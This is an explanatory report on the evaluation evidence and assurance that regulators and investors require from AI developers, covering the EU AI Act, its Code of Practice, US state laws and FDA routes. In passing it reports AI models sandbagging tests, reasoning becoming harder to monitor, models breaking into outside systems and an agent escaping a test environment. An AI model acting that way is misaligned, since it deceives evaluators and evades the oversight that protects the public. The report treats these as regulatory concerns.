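# What evaluation evidence regulators and investors require from AI developers, and how much assurance it gives

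## What counts as evaluation evidence, and what is assurance?

Evaluation evidence consists of the results of an AI developer's tests on a system and the documents that show how its staff chose, ran and interpreted those tests. Lawmakers, supervisors and investors increasingly want to see it. The EU's AI Act sets requirements on testing, data quality and accuracy for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, and NIST, the US standards institute, gives voluntary guidance on much the same matters. NTIA's *Recommendations* (2024), from a US agency that advises the president on information policy, lists workers, customers and shareholders alongside regulators as people who need reliable information about AI systems.

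Regulators and investors want evaluation evidence to give them assurance, meaning justified confidence, held by someone other than the developer, that a statement about the system is true. According to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), the term came from accountancy and spread to fields such as cyber security. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international vocabulary standard, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". On that definition, assurance always concerns a particular claim, so calling a model "assured" means nothing unless the claim is specified. Assurance also requires grounds, so a regulator who trusts a company on its reputation has confidence but no assurance.

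An evaluation is a planned test of an AI system that yields a result about its abilities, behaviour or performance. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describe a typical one: physicians put 222 questions from patients to four public chatbots and graded the 888 answers, of which between 5% and 13% were unsafe, depending on the chatbot. The percentages are the result. The list of questions and the rule for calling an answer "unsafe" belong to the evidence too, because without them nobody can tell what the percentages mean. (They do not mean that patients get unsafe advice 5% to 13% of the time. The study did not sample ordinary use.)

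*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading developers, uses "evaluation" more broadly, to mean any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation behind it. The narrower sense is more useful for judging a file of documents because it separates tests of the system from process evidence, which is proof that a procedure exists and that people followed it.

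Process evidence can show that a control is well designed or, when it is stronger, that the control operates in practice. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) borrow this distinction from internal auditing in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They suggest checking a company's written safety framework by looking for documented occasions when it stopped or changed a release, and checking board minutes for releases that went ahead despite unresolved objections. Checks like these can establish that a company takes its rules seriously, but not how its system behaves.

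### A tool that reads chest scans

Suppose a company sells software that reads chest scans and flags patients who may have a certain lung condition. The company claims in its brochure that the tool finds 95% of cases. This figure is the tool's sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom it flags. If 2% of scanned patients have the condition, then 200 out of 10,000 are ill, and the tool should flag 190 of them and miss 10.

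Sensitivity leaves out the 9,800 healthy patients, so software that flagged every scan would score 100% and be worthless. Overall accuracy is no better as a summary measure, because software that never flagged anyone would be right about 98% of patients.

The tool contains a model, a trained network that turns a scan into a score. NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024) treats a model as one component of an AI system. The product also includes the software that prepares the image, the cut-off above which a score becomes a flag, and the screen where a radiologist sees it. Lowering the cut-off will make the tool find more cases and raise more false alarms, even though the model is unchanged.

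Products built on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have many more such parts. Brundage and colleagues list standing instructions to the model, filters on inputs and outputs, search sources and outside tools, and they warn against treating a test of one configuration as a test of the system in use. Doing so can understate or overstate the risk. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still enable harm once a developer builds it into software that takes many steps on its own. Strong controls, on the other hand, may make a model with worrying raw abilities low-risk.

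A claim is the specific statement that the evidence is meant to support. ISO/IEC/IEEE require it to be a true-or-false statement that a precisely defined property stays within certain limits, with a stated uncertainty, for a stated time and under stated conditions. "Finds 95% of cases" is incomplete by that definition. A complete claim might be that, for two years after release, version 2 of the tool, at its factory cut-off, flags at least 95% of adults whose later diagnosis confirms the condition, in hospitals with the listed types of scanner. It would also include a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true figure a stated share of the time, usually 95%.

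### Four questions for the file

Suppose the company's file holds four documents: a test plan, a description of the test data, the results, and a plan for monitoring the tool after release. An outsider who opens it can ask:

- Did the company follow its procedure?
- Did it report the results correctly?
- Do the results hold under operating conditions, that is, with the users, inputs and settings the tool meets at work?
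- Do they support the claim the company makes?

Each document bears on more than one of these, though seldom equally.

| Document | Procedure | Reporting | Operating conditions | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test plan | Main source: steps fixed in advance, to compare with the logs | Measures and exclusions fixed in advance, so that a later switch is visible | Intended hospitals and users | The wording of the claim and the definition of a "case" |
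| Description of test data | Whether the scans match the plan | Number of patients, to check against the results | Main source: which hospitals, scanners and patients | How doctors established who was ill |
| Results | Dates and software version | Main source: output for each patient, open to a recount | Figures by hospital or scanner, if the company broke them down | The figure itself and its uncertainty |
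| Monitoring plan | Proof that a monitoring procedure exists | Little | Nothing on the day of release; later, the data that staff collect under it | What finding would make the company withdraw the claim |

The monitoring plan is easy to overrate because, at release, it is only a promise to collect data. Only data collected after release can show whether the tool still performs as it did in the test, or whether drift (a change in the patients, the right answers or the software itself) has made the test out of date.

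A good answer to one of the four questions does not guarantee a good answer to the next. Suppose the company followed its procedure. The plan called for 400 scans from patients with the condition, and staff collected and ran all 400. The software could not read 20 of them, and the plan had no rule for unreadable scans, so an analyst left them out. The tool flagged 361 of the remaining 380, or 95%, but only about 90% of all 400. Nobody broke a rule, yet the reported sensitivity is wrong. Outsiders will rarely catch such an error from published material. Brundage and colleagues complain that developers seldom publish the precise conditions of a test or enough detail to show whether they softened or withheld bad findings.

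If the company reruns the test with a better image reader and gets a genuine 95%, that result describes only 400 scans from certain hospitals. Mukundan and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, which found that the performance of software for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays varied from hospital to hospital. The study also found evidence that models could exploit information specific to a hospital. If one hospital has more pneumonia patients and its images look recognisably different, a model can score well by recognising the hospital. Splitting a single hospital group's scans at random into training and test sets does not expose the problem, because the same shortcut works in both sets.

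The operating conditions also include the people who use the system. In a 2026 experiment by Bean and colleagues, which Mukundan and colleagues also discuss, 1,298 participants worked through ten medical scenarios. The language models did well when tested alone, but participants who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than a control group with its usual resources. The model scores may have been correct, but a health service that bought the product because of them would have been disappointed with the results.

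A well-run trial that randomly assigns real users access to an AI system can establish that access caused a difference. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes explicit that this finding does not by itself extend to other populations, tasks, organisations or versions of the system.

Even if the 95% figure holds in every hospital that buys the tool, it may not support the company's claim. If the company decided who was ill by asking radiologists to read the same scans, any cases they missed were not counted, and the 95% measures agreement with radiologists. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. The company may also stretch "finds 95% of cases" into "saves lives" in its brochure, but saving lives depends on what doctors do with the flag and whether treatment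 works.

Mukundan and colleagues give an example where the evidence fits the claim. Software was used to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, where the disease has visible signs, and it agreed closely with a reference standard set by ophthalmologists. Mukundan and colleagues conclude that this evidence supports the claim that the software detects the disease, but that using it to decide on referral or treatment in a given clinic needs further evidence. They contrast this with a hiring model that predicts how long people stay in a job. Even if the forecast is accurate, it does not support an employer's conclusion that a low score shows a lack of diligence.

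*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews tests for properties such as situational awareness, roughly a model's grasp of its own circumstances. The review omits one standard check, comparing a test with an accepted measure of the same property, because no accepted measure exists for these properties. Medical tests are easier to check this way because a later diagnosis can settle who was ill.

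A tool with poor documentation may well find 97% of cases, but an outsider has no grounds for thinking so. A busy official is probably more tempted to assume that a fully documented tool works than that a poorly documented one doesn't. As Mukundan and colleagues write, "A completed template alone provides no assurance."

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Financial auditors work to two levels of assurance. An audit of a company's annual accounts aims at reasonable assurance, and a lighter review aims at limited assurance. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for work other than audits and reviews of past accounts, applies both levels to subjects such as sustainability reports.

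The board defines reasonable and limited assurance by the risk that the practitioner signs off on information that is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must reduce that risk to an acceptably low level, and then gives a positive opinion that the company has reported correctly in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk and states the conclusion in negative form, saying that nothing came to their attention that suggests the report is wrong. With the scan tool, limited assurance on the results might mean interviewing the test team and checking that the totals add up. Reasonable assurance might mean drawing a sample of patients, rerunning the software on their scans and comparing the labels with hospital records.

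The IAASB says the level of assurance cannot ordinarily be quantified, so a reasonable-assurance opinion is a different kind of thing from a 95% confidence interval. Limited assurance ranges from a little more than inconsequential to just short of reasonable. Neither limited nor reasonable assurance is absolute, because auditors test selectively and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

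The level of assurance also doesn't depend on which of the four questions the auditor took on. An auditor can give reasonable assurance that a company's internal controls worked, which only answers a question about procedure. In *Limited vs reasonable assurance* (2024), an explainer from the British accountants' institute ICAEW, Gill Spaul of the accounting network Crowe Global says that a reasonable-assurance opinion on environmental reporting does not mean that the company is "incredibly green", only that it has reported appropriately. Extra checking can't make up for bad criteria either. Under the IAASB standard, criteria that are unsuitable for one level are unsuitable for the other. If the scan company defined a "case" badly, a more thorough auditor will confirm the wrong number with more confidence.

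Brundage and colleagues have adapted the scheme to AI developers, with limited assurance as the lowest of four levels. Their sample conclusion for a three-week engagement is "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". They expect an audit at this level to miss abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, meaning skilled effort to draw out what a model can do. The conclusion therefore doesn't establish that the system cannot assist with such attacks, though a hurried reader will take it that way.

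### Regulator, investor, user

How much assurance is enough depends on who is relying on it. The IAASB's rule of thumb is that people need more assurance when a wrong conclusion would have worse consequences for them.

A regulator has to treat competing manufacturers alike and may have to act after patients are harmed, so it needs records in a comparable form, someone accountable for them, and monitoring that would reveal a failure. An investor, who will never use the tool, needs to know whether the company's announcements report the 95% correctly and whether a recall or lawsuit is likely to eliminate its revenue. Few investors can judge test data themselves, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues expect outside audits to make investment easier.

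A hospital, on the other hand, wants to know how the tool performs on its own scanners and patients, and a doctor looking at a flagged scan wants to know whether that patient is ill. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. Among 10,000 patients, it then flags 190 who have the condition and 980 who do not, so a flagged patient has about a one-in-six chance of being ill, which cannot be calculated from the brochure's 95% figure alone.

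## What must developers of the most capable models show regulators?

Unlike a chest-scan tool, a general-purpose model has no single job for its developer to make a claim about. Lawmakers in the EU and three US states have instead focused on the claim, roughly, that the model is unlikely to contribute to a disaster. The EU requires much more evidence for this than the states do, but most of it goes only to regulators, while developers must publish most of what the states require.

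### What the AI Act requires of everyone

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act covers every provider of a general-purpose model. CSET (2025), a think tank at Georgetown University, describes these as models trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic). Providers must write technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also provide information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

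Annex XI lists the contents of the technical documentation, and its first section applies to all providers. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, the standard form for this section covers licences, architecture, intended uses, training methods, data, and the use of energy and computing power. A provider could complete the form without reporting any test results.

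Annex XI requires test results only from providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. Under its second section, these providers must describe their evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria and metrics they used and how they looked for the model's limitations. Article 55 also requires them to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

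The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's guidance on these duties expected only 5 to 15 providers to qualify. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warn that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years and ask the Commission to update it.

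These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The Code of Practice and who has signed it

The requirement to "assess and reduce systemic risks" is broad enough to cover anything from an afternoon's meeting to a year of experiments. The EU tried to make it more specific in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers Article 55. The European Commission (2025) also assigns Section 2 of Annex XI to that chapter, while a separate Transparency chapter covers Section 1.

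The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, which is binding. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance through other means. Companies that sign get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. CSET calls this a "presumption of conformity", but the drafters, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

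The European Commission lists 21 signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. The Act still applies to any models these companies put on the EU market, but nobody has published an account as detailed as the Code of what they would have to show instead. They will probably be measured against the Code too, since CSET expects it to indicate the rigour required of companies that choose another way to comply.

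### The framework

A signatory must first write a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it manages severe risks across its models. The framework specifies when staff will run quick tests during development, who is responsible for each part of the process, and what criteria the company will use to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

These criteria usually take the form of risk tiers. Each tier describes a capability, such as guiding a novice through a cyberattack on a power grid, and the framework lists the safeguards the company would need once a model had that capability. Tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not reached. The company must also estimate when it will have a model in the next tier.

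Companies define the tiers themselves. CSET thinks the Code still constrains them, because a company that has set its limits in advance cannot adjust them when a release is due. I give this argument less weight than CSET does.

The Code also lets a company revise its framework if it records what it changed and why, and gives the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days. A company can therefore loosen a limit shortly before a release, though the change will be on record.

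Before putting a model on the market, the company works through four steps. It identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, adds safeguards and starts again. Four risks are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- humans losing control of the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

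For each risk, the Code requires the company to estimate how probable and how severe the harm is. The estimate can be numerical, but a single word such as "moderate" is enough. Two companies with identical test results could therefore report "moderate" and "a 2–5% chance of damage above €1 billion" and both comply with the Code, although later events could provide evidence against only the second estimate.

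### The Model Report

The company reports the results to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. The report's central claim is that the model's systemic risks are acceptable by the company's own criteria. The company must justify this claim in detail, describe the safety margin it has allowed for error, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. These conditions are valuable because they let the AI Office know in advance which developments should concern it.

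Underneath the claim comes the evidence. Samwald and colleagues require all evaluation results that bear on the systemic risks, along with:

- the tasks in each test, and how staff ran and scored them
- the effort that went into elicitation
- comparisons with human performance, where these apply
- the access and resources that internal and outside testers had
- any available reports from the outside testers
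- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test

The samples let an official read what the model wrote, but five are too few to check a score. If the scoring software misgraded one answer in ten, the chance that five random samples include none of the misgraded answers is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With 30 samples, it falls to about 4%. The AI Office may ask for more samples, and it probably should for any test that a release decision depends on.

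The company must deliver the report by the day it releases the model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The AI Office does not have to approve it first. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, with an interim version in its place. The interim version contains the company's reasons for releasing the model but need not contain the test results, so people may be using a model for three weeks before any regulator sees the evidence.

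### What Appendix 3 asks of the tests

Appendix 3 of the chapter sets the standard for evaluations. They need internal validity, meaning the result is accurate within the test setting, and external validity, meaning it is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside that setting. They must also be reproducible, so that someone else using the same data and code under the same conditions gets a consistent result.

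The glossary gives examples of how a company might demonstrate each. For internal validity, the examples include "large enough sample sizes", measures of statistical significance, and keeping test questions out of the training data. For external validity, a company might document how the test environment differs from the real one. But the Code sets no minimum number of test cases and does not require a confidence interval.

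It is stricter about elicitation. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out the model's capabilities as the people who might misuse it. If a criminal group could retrain the model to remove its refusals, for example, testers would learn little about the danger from testing the version that refuses. Testers must also give the model tools like those it will have in use, and minimise the risk that it deceives them, for instance by deliberately underperforming.

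Test results still depend on how the company scores them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, takes an example from OpenAI's published safety documentation for its GPT-6 Astra model. When Astra refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. If a model completes 30 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and refuses 50, it scores 80% under OpenAI's rule, but 30% if refusals count as failures. OpenAI disclosed its choice, which is the cautious one because it risks overstating the danger rather than understating it. Martino Lena objects that nothing in the document distinguishes this choice between two kinds of error from a purely technical one.

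She cites a harder case from the same document. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become more difficult to monitor, but released the model anyway, treating its good behaviour as the main safeguard. No further test could have settled whether releasing it was acceptable. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make such judgements, so that they have to explain each judgement and outsiders can compare companies.

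Under Appendix 3, test teams should also combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk being tested. Suitable qualifications include a PhD or three years' relevant work. The teams need adequate computing power and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most tests.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. One is for a company that searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint any. That company must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

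The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, it must score no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the company must know of no other reason to think it materially riskier. The reference can be a model released before the Code came out, even one that never went through the full process, if the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than anything from before July 2025, so this option matters little for them, but a developer of smaller models could rely on it for years.

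### When the report must change

A company must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification no longer holds. This could happen because new tools or further training make the model more capable, a serious incident occurs, or researchers show that a test predicted real behaviour poorly. If the company itself is changing the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

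For its most capable models, a company must also send an update at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe. Samwald and colleagues separately require monitoring after release, which feeds into these updates.

Signatories have to make little of this public. They are required to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive material. CSET criticises this because it limits outside scrutiny. An investor or a hospital that wants to know how a model performed in its tests has to rely on what the developer chooses to release.

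### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the AI Office could talk to providers but not compel them. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself, and Article 93 lets it require corrective measures. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in September that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

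*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, describes technical discussions with providers as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where those fall short. Under *Article 91*, as published by the Commission, a formal request for information must state its purpose and legal basis, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

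Evaluations under Article 92 would give the AI Office evidence that did not come from the developer. In March 2026 the Commission put forward draft rules for these evaluations. According to *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), the rules would entitle evaluators to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the infrastructure it runs on, and every level of access the provider's own employees have. The Commission could also make the provider switch off any logging that would let the provider track the tests.

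Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute and favours strict enforcement, supports those provisions but finds gaps elsewhere in the draft. It set no rules on how long an evaluation should last and did not require the Commission to publish findings. It also did not make clear that evaluators could test a model both with and without its safeguards. Its independence criteria for outside experts covered the previous 12 months, whereas the EU's medicines agency bars experts who worked in the pharmaceutical industry within the previous three years. Uuk accepts that a strict rule might leave too few qualified people for now, and suggests phasing one in from August 2028.

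The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer who represents providers before the office. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the subjects to Euractiv for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know:

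- how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor use after release

She did not name the recipients, and said that some providers had not received a request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Separately, more than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

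By October the Commission was naming companies, with Virkkunen saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after incidents over the summer in which their models broke into outside organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had judged that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that, in a further round in November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter covered in the same issue, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers tell it, because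 the most demanding duties still rely on self-declaration.

The AI Office has little capacity to check developers' results itself. Just before its enforcement powers took effect, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit responsible for evaluations. The Code's drafters had called for 100 in the office's safety unit. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, but a few dozen people can reproduce only a small part of the leading developers' testing, so they have to choose which results to check.

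### Does the Act reach models that are still in testing?

An OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape during testing.

The argument against coverage is that Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development activity before a model goes on the market. The Model Report deadline fits that reading, since the report is due on the day of release. In favor of coverage, the Code cites recitals 114 and 115 for the principle that providers should manage systemic risks along the model's entire lifecycle, including development before release. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves, so a court could rule either way.

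The problem is less pressing for OpenAI and Anthropic because both have signed the Code. They have committed to testing during development and to reporting serious incidents at any stage, with cyberattacks reported within five days. But if the narrow reading of the Act is correct, a developer that has not signed might have no obligations to the AI Office for a model it has yet to release.

### California, New York and Illinois

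The three state laws have much in common, and the law firm Latham & Watkins compares them in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day as New York's, but its main duties don't apply until 2028.

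All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and reserve the heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a model carrying out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

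A large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models and responds to incidents. Under the Illinois law, it must also comply with what it has published. That gives a prosecutor something definite to enforce, but it also encourages developers to write vaguely, because a promise of "appropriate testing" is hard to break.

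Before releasing a new or substantially changed model, every covered developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. According to Latham & Watkins' description of the laws, developers need not publish the test questions, the scoring rules or any of the model's answers.

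The table separates the AI Act from the Code because the Act binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, while the Code binds only those who sign it. The three state laws share a column because they are the same on these points.

| Evaluation detail | AI Act | EU Code of Practice | State laws (large developers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of acceptable risk | Left to developer | Developer sets and justifies it | Developer sets and publishes it |
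| Test results | To the AI Office on request | All relevant results, to the AI Office | Published summary |
| Tasks and scoring | Criteria and metrics | Full description | Left to developer |
| Elicitation | Left to developer | Minimum standard and description | Left to developer |
| Sample outputs | Left to developer | At least five per test | Left to developer |
| Number of test cases | Left to developer | Left to developer | Left to developer |
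| Confidence intervals | Left to developer | Left to developer | Left to developer |
| Outside evaluators | Left to developer | Required, with two exceptions | Developer discloses their role |

The states may be ahead of the EU on unreleased models. Illinois requires large developers to send a state agency quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Latham & Watkins lists this among the duties that overlap with California's law, New York's, or both. Developers have 15 days to report a critical incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an annual outside audit, starting in 2028.

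State penalties are much lower than the EU's. A first violation costs at most $1 million in any of the three states, and later violations cost up to $3 million in New York and Illinois. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $300 million for a developer with $10 billion in revenue.

### Federal bills and attempts to override the states

Congress could override these laws, with or without setting a national standard. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Illinois enacted SB 315 seven months later.

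Some federal proposals would add duties instead. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Federal review of new frontier models is currently voluntary, under an executive order Trump issued in June 2026.

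Illinois's law lets a developer comply by following federal rules or guidance that the state agency has designated as substantially equivalent. The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks a federal framework with audits, incident reports and risk assessments could qualify, but a voluntary review on its own probably would not.

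## What must makers of medical, financial and other high-risk AI products show?

Regulators could set a pass mark for an AI tool with a definite job, such as reading chest scans or scoring loan applicants, but they rarely do. The EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and largely lets the maker decide what that is. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) compares most new medical devices with older ones. US bank and insurance supervisors ask firms how they manage their models, but mostly let the firms set the standard of performance.

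### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act's high-risk category covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and biometric identification. It also covers products that already need an outside check under EU safety law, including most diagnostic software. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the category's duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. Until August 2028, the scan tool's maker must mainly comply with the EU's Medical Devices Regulation. That regulation already imposes binding duties on documentation and monitoring after release, as Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues note in *Beyond Component Testing* (2026).

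Once the duties apply, the provider (the Act's word for the maker) must meet the following requirements.

| Provision | Requirement | What it could mean for the scan tool |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Risk management, with tests against metrics and thresholds that the provider set beforehand | "Flags at least 95% of ill patients and at most 10% of healthy ones" |
| Article 10 | Training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible | Scans from the kinds of hospital, scanner and patient the tool will meet |
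| Article 11 and Annex IV | A technical file, complete before release | The test plan, the description of the data and the results |
| Article 12 | Automatic logs | A record of when the tool ran and what it flagged |
| Article 13 | Instructions with accuracy figures and known limitations | A warning that the tool does worse on images from portable scanners |
| Article 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system | A radiologist can dismiss a flag, and knows the risk of trusting it too much |
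| Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Stable results when an image is slightly blurred |
| Article 17 | A quality-management system, including written test procedures | Rules on who tests each version, and when |

The company must choose its thresholds before it tests, so it can't see a result of 91% and then set the target at 90%. But the Act doesn't specify any thresholds. A competitor could comply with a target of 80% if it met that target and could defend it as appropriate for the tool's purpose. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which may eventually make such a low target harder to defend.

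Annex IV is more specific about records than about results. The technical file must describe the test procedures and the main characteristics of the test data. It must also contain the metrics for accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination, the test logs, and all test reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons". The provider must explain why its metrics suit the system and state how accurate the system is for the specific groups of people it will be used on.

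A signature gives the authorities someone to hold responsible, and people probably read a report more carefully before signing it. But it doesn't prevent honest mistakes, since the analyst who left out 20 unreadable scans, and so reported 95% instead of 90%, would still have signed.

### Who checks the technical file?

For most uses in Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider checks its own compliance. Under the procedure in Annex VI, it verifies that its quality-management system meets Article 17, examines the technical file against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity. No outsider has to see the evidence before release, although the provider must keep the file for ten years and give it to the authorities on request.

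Biometric systems are an exception, because their providers can assess their own systems only if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a national government has authorised to check products. Medical devices follow the procedure in the Medical Devices Regulation, which normally involves a notified body for diagnostic software. The notified body will check compliance with the AI Act at the same time.

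A credit-scoring company can complete the Annex VI self-assessment by comparing its documents with the Act and with each other, without anyone having to rerun a test. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that put a compliance assessment at up to two and a half days and about €7,500 per system. That would pay for a careful reading of the file but hardly for new tests. GovAgentic (2026), a website on AI governance, therefore overstates what self-assessment does when it says that policy documents describe intent while conformity assessments "verify outcomes".

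Careful readers can also disagree about whether a system complies. Marino and colleagues had a language model write 120 excerpts from the technical files of fictional high-risk systems, because almost no real files are public. Three people with legal training then rated each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). Their agreement was moderate, at 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They disagreed most over Article 10, on data, and Article 15, on accuracy. For one credit-scoring system, they rated the risk management 1, 5 and 5.

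Experienced assessors might agree more often, since some of the six raters were students and two were consistently harsher or more lenient than the rest. But a provider that assesses itself needs only one rater and can choose a lenient one.

Harmonised standards should reduce the room for disagreement. These are European standards, written at the Commission's request, that translate a law into technical terms. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. Delays to the standards were one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. According to GovAgentic, the first to reach public enquiry was prEN 18286, in October 2025. The "pr" marks it as a draft, so following it creates no presumption of compliance.

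prEN 18286 covers quality management, so it bears on Article 17. A company that follows it will have good process evidence, but could still sell a tool that misses a fifth of cases. Standards on data and accuracy would do more to settle what counts as "sufficiently representative" or "appropriate", the words on which a dispute about the scan tool would probably turn.

### The FDA's three main routes

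In the US, the scan company would need the FDA's permission before it could sell the tool. There are three main routes:

- 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the statute, for a device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate
- De Novo classification, for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate
- premarket approval, for the riskiest devices, whose makers must show safety and effectiveness directly, usually with clinical studies

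Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, often with limited clinical evidence, according to the online guide *FDA Guidance on AI in Medical Devices*. A successful De Novo request makes 510(k) clearance easier for competitors, because they can use the new device as their predicate.

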